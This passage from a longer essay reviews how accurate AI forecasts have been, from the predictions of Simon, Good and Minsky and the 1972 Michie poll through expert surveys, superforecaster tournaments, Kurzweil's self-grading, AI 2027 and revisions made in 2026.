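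Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, traced many early predictions to their sources and found that some sound less extreme in context. Simon's best-known prediction was that in twenty years machines would be able to do all the work that people can. He wrote it in 1960, though many writers date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI.

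The context only slightly excuses Simon's prediction. An economist can say that people will keep some jobs even if machines can do all of them, because using the machines elsewhere may be more profitable. Simon was leaving out the cost part of HLMI, but he still wrote that machines would be technologically capable of any work by 1980. They were nowhere near that, and counting from 1965 extends the deadline by only five years.

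The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecasts several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that surpassed every human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date was 16 years away in 1962 but 24 years away in 1970. Good deserves credit for giving ranges, which hardly anyone else did, but the last one ended in 2004 without such a machine.

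### The remark that Minsky denied

The most quoted prediction of the period may not be genuine. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being".

Minsky denied the quotation at once in a long rebuttal, and later called it made up. Bert Raphael, one of the Stanford researchers, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could explore the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

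Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981, so it may be what he wished he had thought in 1970. In a 1967 book, Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is 30 years, that prediction failed in 1997. The evidence that Minsky was overconfident therefore doesn't depend on the *Life* article, and the book is a better example.

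### Predictions that were too pessimistic

Critics of AI also made mistakes. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate between languages because translation takes intuition. Muehlhauser, who gave up on Taube's book after four chapters, thought Taube was also arguing that machines can't learn, although Taube admitted that some programs had already learned to play checkers.

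In a 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus observed that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He argued that good players notice promising moves without checking all the others, and that programs could not do this. Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. His critics said he had declared chess impossible for computers, but Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965.

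He had a point about the quotation, but his argument did imply that chess programs would struggle as long as they relied on checking moves. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by checking about 200 million positions a second, without anything like human intuition.

But Dreyfus was mostly right about the larger question. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were mostly correct and made for roughly the right reasons. Some early AI researchers had believed that a machine able to play great chess would have the core of human intelligence. When a machine did play great chess, it couldn't do anything else. Simon and Newell were 30 years too early about chess and Dreyfus was too pessimistic about it, but neither side could have learned much from the result about when general intelligence would arrive.

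### What the rest of the profession thought

Most early papers on AI give no date for human-level machines, so the people who did publish dates may have been unusual. A 1972 poll, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, suggests that they were. The participants were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it isn't clear who ran the poll. They were asked how long it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence, and *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a LessWrong post, gives the number who chose each answer.

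| Time from 1972 | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The median answer in Michie's survey was 50 years. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noted in *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) that this was longer than in almost every survey since. When she wrote, nearly three-quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong.

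Fifty years from 1972 was 2022, and few people would say that the first version of ChatGPT, released that November, had adult human intelligence. On that view, the 37 of 63 respondents (59%) who expected it within 50 years were too optimistic. Some may have been further off than others, because anyone who expected a wait of 35 years had to choose 20 or 50. The wider profession was still far more cautious than Simon or Good.

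Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, was cautious even earlier. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition and judgement were unusually difficult for computers, and that computers might need a quite different design to do them well. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser thinks someone who had studied the field for more than 40 hours in the 1960s would probably have been closer to Shannon's view than to Simon's, though he admits this is easy to say in hindsight.

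Researchers also seem to have learned from the early failures. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow job, such as configuring orders for computers. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, so the common joke that AI researchers have promised success in 20 years ever since Dartmouth is inaccurate for that period.

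### A collection of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to replace such anecdotes with data. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, had searched literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions, 95 of which gave some date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if a person gave a range and the median expert's answer if the source was a survey.

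Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven of the 95 predictions fell after 2100. Most of these people must have been wrong by decades, no matter who turned out to be right.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about how people choose their dates. One, the Maes–Garreau law, holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of those dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years on either side, about 17% would have fallen in that range by chance, so the theory has almost no support.

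The other theory is that AI always seems to be 15 to 25 years away. A forecaster who says this can claim to be working on something important and is unlikely to be proved wrong before retirement. The data did show a cluster here, with about a third of the predictions falling 16 to 25 years ahead, more than in any other period of that length.

A cluster of predictions around 20 years doesn't by itself prove bias. Twenty is a round number, and people who expect AI within that period have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in 200 years. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) calls the evidence that predictors favor dates about 20 years away weak, and the evidence that bias causes this even weaker.

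The claim that the cluster has stayed in place *whenever* people were asked is especially doubtful. Apart from Michie's poll, which Armstrong's method counts as one prediction, the collection has only eleven predictions from before 1980. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in a cleaned version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012, who made 23 of the predictions. Such a collection is weak evidence of how opinion changed over sixty years.

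### The misread column

The study's most famous finding was that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, and the charts for the two groups looked almost identical. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 34% were in the 16-to-25-year range, compared with 39% of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. If that finding were right, years of work on AI would apparently make no difference to a researcher's forecast.

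*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. One column recorded how each person reached their prediction, with eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority", and 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

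The entry seems to have covered experts who gave only their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who supported her predicted date with a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, was classed as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, was classed as an expert.

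Grace did not have time to classify everyone properly, but Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation for her post.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but their predictions appear to differ. People trying to build general intelligence expected it soonest, which would fit with optimists being more likely to choose that career. Other AI researchers were much more cautious, and people outside these fields were more cautious still.

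*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, a proper survey, found a different order when it asked both groups about the same level of machine intelligence. The experts' dates were typically decades later than the non-experts'. The non-experts who publish predictions are presumably an unrepresentative sample too. We don't know which group is more accurate in either case, so the corrected record removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference but doesn't show that it helps.

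The other findings don't depend on the misread column. Forecasters still contradict one another by decades, the theory about lifespans still fails, and the cluster still appears in every group except "everyone else". Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the 15 predictions that had already failed were about as far ahead as the rest. That finding also holds, but it is weak evidence that newer predictions will fail, because 15 is a small number and only predictions with fairly early dates could have failed by 2012.

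Shah and colleagues repeated the retracted claim in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on safety, nine years after the correction. They were arguing that timelines are uncertain, and the disagreement among experts supports that well enough without the claim. Sarma and colleagues were more careful in 2026, citing only the cluster and warning that it comes from a limited dataset.

### Kurzweil's marks for himself

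Most early forecasters made too few predictions for us to calculate a success rate. Kurzweil, the advocate of accelerating returns, made well over a hundred. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in some detail. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses it as one of five case studies.

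In a 2010 essay, Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009. Of the 147, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his count, 86% were entirely or essentially correct.

In 2013, Armstrong asked volunteers from LessWrong to assess Kurzweil's predictions. He divided the text into 172 predictions and collected 531 judgements. The volunteers chose "true" or "weakly true" 228 times (43%), "false" or "weakly false" 230 times, and couldn't decide in the other 73 cases. Kurzweil had given himself a score twice as high. In a later exercise of the same kind on his predictions for 2019, about two-thirds of the judgements were "false" or "weakly false".

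Kurzweil had an obvious reason to mark his predictions generously, but their wording left him room to do so honestly. If a book says that by 2009 people commonly wear computers in their clothes, one marker may call this correct because such clothes are on sale, while another may call it false because they see nobody wearing them. Kurzweil tends to ask whether a technology exists, and his critics ask whether ordinary people use it. The score also depends on how a marker divides a paragraph. Three easy claims that came true and a hard one that didn't can count as four predictions with a score of 75% or as a single prediction that failed.

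Neither score measures how difficult the predictions were. It was easy to predict in 1999, for example, that portable computers would get lighter. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found this problem throughout the old forecasts it examined, because most of them can't be compared with a simple rival method. Even a score of 43% could be impressive if most of the correct predictions were surprising.

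Kurzweil's most important prediction about AI, that a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, isn't due yet. Under the rules Shah and colleagues describe, three judges each hold two-hour interviews with the machine and with three people, and the machine passes if at least two judges take it for a human. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined probability that it will pass rose from 26% in May 2020 to 80% in October 2024. Kurzweil may well be right, and that would count for more than correct predictions about lighter computers.

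### What nobody wrote down, and what nobody can score yet

The surviving record over-represents bold predictions. A researcher who thinks that AI will take 150 years has little reason to write an article about it, and an editor has little reason to print one. AI Impacts guessed in 2015 that this makes the dates people predict publicly less than a decade earlier than the dates they privately expect. It expected a larger effect, of around two decades, because optimists are more likely to become AI experts.

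Polls avoid the bias introduced when editors choose which predictions to publish, but they still tend to over-represent optimists. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that people who answer questions about when AGI will arrive are almost certainly those who already find the subject meaningful, and notes that Müller and Bostrom acknowledged this about their own survey. Michie's poll probably had the same bias to some degree, so computer scientists in 1972 may have been even more doubtful than it suggests.

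Counting failed predictions can also mislead, because until human-level AI exists, a date for it can be proved too early but not too late. Imagine that 100 forecasters each choose a different year from 1991 to 2090, and that AI arrives in 2040. Their dates are centred almost exactly on the right year. By the end of 2015, though, 25 of the dates have passed and been proved wrong, while the 50 dates after 2040 cannot yet be shown to be too late. Someone who looked only at the dates that had passed would conclude that forecasters are always too optimistic.

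The failed predictions of Simon, Good and Minsky are good evidence that the three men were overconfident. Every predicted date that has passed was too early, but we can't use that to work out how many years to add to a forecast made today.

No one can calculate how well calibrated the early experts were, because they hardly ever gave probabilities. Simon and Newell did not say whether they were 60% or 99% sure of their chess prediction. The 1972 respondents chose a period and apparently weren't asked how confident they were in it.

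## How forecasts made since 2016 have turned out

Forecasts made since 2016 are easier to check than older ones because more of them give probabilities, years or exact benchmark scores. Most groups that researchers surveyed underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, while most of the well-known individuals who named early dates overestimated it.

### Tasks that researchers dated in 2016

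AI Impacts' first survey asked about 32 specific tasks as well as HLMI. For each task, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the year by which the typical researcher saw a 50% chance that AI could do it. Even if these forecasts were perfectly calibrated, about half of the tasks should arrive late, so the pattern of errors across tasks is more informative than any single late task.

Researchers overestimated progress in folding laundry and underestimated progress in writing and mathematics. They gave even odds that by about 2022 a robot would fold clothes as well and as quickly as a typical shop employee, but no robot could by then. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, but GPT-4 could do it in 2023. They did not expect AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for American undergraduates, until around 2050. In November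 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90.

Forecasts for other tasks are hard to score. Researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II by 2022 using only video of the screen. In 2019 Google DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players, but it received data from the game instead of video and still lost to some of the best. The forecast was too late if AlphaStar's result counts, but too early if AI had to meet every condition.

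### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs the monthly expert panel, also held a tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, including AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups.

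Both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The experts had given a 21.4% probability to the score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems, 25% to its score on MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and 43.5% to its score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. The superforecasters had given these scores 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. These four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve.

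The experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters about AI because they were more hopeful about their own field, not because they knew more about it. Experts on climate technology also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Their estimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was about twice the superforecasters' estimate, and both were more than thirty times too high.

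The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The first rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the second rule.

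### One-year forecasts for 2025

Some people who follow AI closely did better on a shorter-term forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people surveyed by the website AI Digest about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so their views were far from typical of AI researchers.

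The forecasters' median predictions for two benchmarks were almost exact. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They underestimated progress in computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity contests (62% forecast, 82% actual).

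They overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, where they expected 88% and the best score was 80.9%. According to the post, faulty questions are unlikely to have held the scores down. But OpenAI has since reported faulty tests in many of the problems that models often failed, so flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the gap.

The respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated public concern about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers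 or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were no more or less accurate overall than those who expected it later. The two groups can predict benchmark scores equally well and still disagree about when HLMI will arrive if they disagree about what a high score means. An accurate FrontierMath forecast therefore doesn't show that the same person's HLMI forecast is right.

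### The expert panel and Todd's own marks

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel of experts has underestimated AI progress even over short periods. A survey open from 20 November to 20 December 2025 asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

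The experts' forecast appears to have been off by five years, but GPT-5.2's score came from solving just five of the test's 15 problems. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still wrong, since the question was about the score itself, but the score is weaker evidence of how much AI had improved.

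*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd reports that the LiveCodeBench Pro score reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies were earning $100 billion by July.

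Todd is on the panel, so he is scoring his own forecasts too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast scores on the same benchmark months earlier and were much closer, so the panel's error was avoidable.

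He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores follow. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has roughly doubled its odds of solving a problem. An improvement of the same size takes a model from 10% to nearly 20%, not 12%.

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress suits his earlier argument. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But he reports his own misses in detail, and other people can check most of the scores. By his count, three of his panel forecasts fell within his ranges and two were much too slow.

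### Mathematics as a test case

The largest error in any of these surveys may be a forecast about mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an AI model had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

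Nobody has yet formally validated the proof. Todd wrote in late October that this could take several years. He also says that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, but the Economist article he links to attributes this claim to OpenAI.

If the proof is right, the median researcher's forecast was 28 years too late. That forecast gave a 50% chance of a solution by 2054. If the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance over 29 years implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Events given a 4% chance do sometimes happen, so we can't conclude much from this one alone. But AI also did better than forecasters expected on the Olympiad and the Putnam.

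AI models have now done well at the Olympiad two years in a row. ThatsMaths' *A Golden Age of Mathematics may be at Hand* (2026) reports that two models reached gold-medal scores in 2025, and that several solved all six problems in 2026, when only 1% of the students did. Todd admits he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. That was a reasonable expectation, but it would be strong evidence against it if AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

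The official rules make some of these forecasts look better than they were. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

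The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a probability of about 20% for 2030. For the Navier–Stokes proof to count by then, a journal would have to publish it by the end of 2028 and mathematicians would have to accept it soon after the two-year wait. The institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, which was for the Poincaré conjecture. If it took that long again, the correct answer for 2030 would be "no" even if the proof was right.

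Todd calls his own estimate, 7% by December 2027, "woefully off". If he was answering the panel's question, the estimate will probably still score well because of the two-year rule. He is right to criticize it, though, because he based the low figure on what AI could do. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a similar complication, because it requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median date among its 17 forecasters is December 2035.

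A few people were close. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting the progress in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Mayland recalls Demis Hassabis saying in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The date was about right, but a different company solved one. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one during 2025, which was too early.

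### Early dates that passed

McLau's forecast comes from a yearly collection on LessWrong by jessicata, who finds that the predictions she gathered about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. This seems to contradict Todd, but much of the difference comes from how the forecasts were sampled. Her collection over-represents bold predictions, as the early record did, whereas FRI asks everyone on its panel the same question, including its cautious members.

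In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. jessicata marks this false as of September 2025. Her readers argued about whether he meant lines of code, which AI can produce in any quantity, or useful code that companies adopt. One linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even for lines of code at Anthropic. Amodei seems to have been wrong on either reading, and by more if he meant useful code.

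Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. jessicata marks this mostly false, although AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk gave a later date with more confidence, saying that an AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure".

Todd thinks laboratory leaders were only slightly too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, something they promised within six months took six to 18 months. If the 90% that Amodei predicted arrived a year late, his forecast was still far closer than that of a researcher who didn't expect it for a decade. But the same proportional error causes a longer delay when the forecast is longer. If the rule applied to a prediction of AGI in three years, AGI could take up to nine. The rule describes short-term promises about coding and benchmarks, and nobody knows whether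 it extends to AGI.

Sceptics were sometimes more accurate than optimists in the same period. jessicata judges Marcus correct in predicting that, by the end of 2025, no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks on a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage for a bet.

The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes about ten predictions each year and grades the previous year's. In 2024 it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall, but investment rose. It also predicted a breakout video game based on generative AI, but none appeared. It correctly predicted that an open model would soon compete with OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek released one within months. It also predicted that a major machine learning conference or workshop would accept a paper written by an AI system, and a workshop did in 2025. Including workshops made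 this prediction much easier to fulfill, because they have lower standards than conferences. Like Kurzweil, the report's authors write and grade their own predictions, so their success rate would mean little by itself.

### AI 2027 and its changing dates

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. Many readers took 2027 as the authors' prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the authors, explained at the time that 2027 was the year Kokotajlo considered most likely (his mode), but his median had already moved to 2028.

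A forecast's mode, the most likely year, can easily differ from its median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in each of the next two years, and 45% after that. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, major newspapers compared the authors' old modes with their new medians and so exaggerated how much the forecasts had changed.

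The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, from December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. An important reason was that its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. With Lifland's preferred settings, the model forecast an automated coder in May 2031.

In 2026, forecast dates then moved earlier. In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and said it was "somewhat more confident" in them because its evidence and modelling had improved. The project also graded its AI 2027 scenario and, according to Todd, found that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace described. At that pace, an event that the scenario put 20 months after publication would take between 22 and 29 months. AI 2027 was too fast overall, but it was much closer than most of the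 surveys. It underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Its largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

### The November surprise

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. This surprised the AI Futures Project within three months of its August update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress. The error was in their estimate of AI's effect on the pace of progress, which they had lowered in December 2025.

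Such a result should reduce trust in the model, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a reader had given the model an 80% chance of being roughly right and had given the other 20% to a rival model that put the probability of this speed-up at 30%. Multiplying each model's chance by the probability it gave the speed-up yields 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the model and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the rival. The reader should now give the model a chance of only 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.06), or about 35%.

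However, this assumes METR's estimate is correct. If the speed-up was 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would account for a speed-up of 1.24 times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast would then have been right, since according to Zvi he had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026.

Observers disagreed about how surprising the report was. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, says that it changed the minds of some experts who had thought AI was further from recursive self-improvement (RSI). Zvi wasn't surprised by the report and made only minor changes to his views, but he was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He argued that anyone who made a large revision had previously been mistaken. That is too harsh as a general rule, since a good forecaster will sometimes be surprised, but it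 seems fair about people who had given the result a very low probability.

Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without it. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

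They used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods start from recent figures about a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One method runs the same model that had just been wrong and keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate. It gives February 2027, or a later date if the runs must also match a weaker speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

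The authors published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They have some possible explanations for why the August model failed but no strong conclusions, which makes the new dates harder to trust.

### What frequent revisions tell us

A forecaster should change her dates when new evidence warrants it, although people often treat frequent changes as a sign of unreliability. The direction of the changes is a better guide to reliability than their number. If her next revision is likely to be earlier, she should have moved her date already, so the direction of a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict.

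The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later and then earlier, which fits this standard. AI Impacts' combined date for HLMI has moved earlier in every new survey. The cause could be a run of surprises, a change in who answered, or researchers reacting too little each time.

The size of the changes matters too. If a calibrated forecaster starts at 50% and uses new evidence correctly, the squares of all her changes will add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. A single jump from 50% to 100% gives exactly 0.25. If she instead goes from 50% to 80%, down to 30% and back to 80%, her squared changes already total 0.59, so she is probably overreacting to the news. A record of many questions could prove this, but one history can't, because the rule holds only on average. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions, so someone could run this test on its forecasts.

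Frequent revisions also make it easy to claim success. A person who predicted 2027, then 2031, then 2027 again can claim a correct forecast if either year turns out to be right. A fair method would score every forecast for as long as the person held it.

### Who erred, and in which direction

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Robot folds laundry | About 2022 | Not by 2022 | Too fast |
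| AI researchers, 2016 | Match best Putnam entrants | About 2050 | 2025 | Too slow by 25 years |
| Experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Claimed in 2026, not validated | Too slow by 28 years, if the proof holds |
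| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| AI Digest respondents | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow by nearly half |
| Expert panel, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow by at least 19 points |
| Todd, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow by at least 62 points |
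| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | 2025 | Mostly false | Too fast |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | False by then | Too fast |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Overall pace of the scenario | 100% | 70–90% | Too fast by 10–30% |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November | Under 4% chance | METR's estimate implies it | Too slow, if METR is right |

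The rows aren't independent, so counting them would be misleading. One year of fast progress in language models affected most of the forecasts about tests and revenue.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Revenue is the only economic measure that forecasters have clearly underestimated, and it measures what customers pay for AI rather than AI's effect on the economy. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller miss than those on the benchmarks. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far there hasn't been one. This was easy to forecast correctly, because simply assuming no change would have given the same answer.

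The more ambitious economic forecasts are for later years. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours and use 7% of the country's electricity by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity did, and a 35% chance that it will matter more. Superforecasters gave nearly the same figures.

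Forecasts that AGI will arrive by a future date can't be scored yet, but the first important deadlines are close. Musk's revised deadline is the end of 2026. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Sam Altman said AGI would probably arrive during the current American president's term, which ends in January 2029. People will probably argue about definitions when the first two deadlines pass, because models already do some of what Musk and Anthropic described.

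FRI's 2022 tournament avoided that argument by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. We can't tell which group to believe from the questions that have already resolved. People's accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, including those from AI.

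## How much weight expert confidence deserves

Premise 6 treats experts' confidence as good evidence that machine intelligence is near. Psychologists have spent decades comparing the confidence of experts in other fields with their results.

### Scoring a confident forecaster

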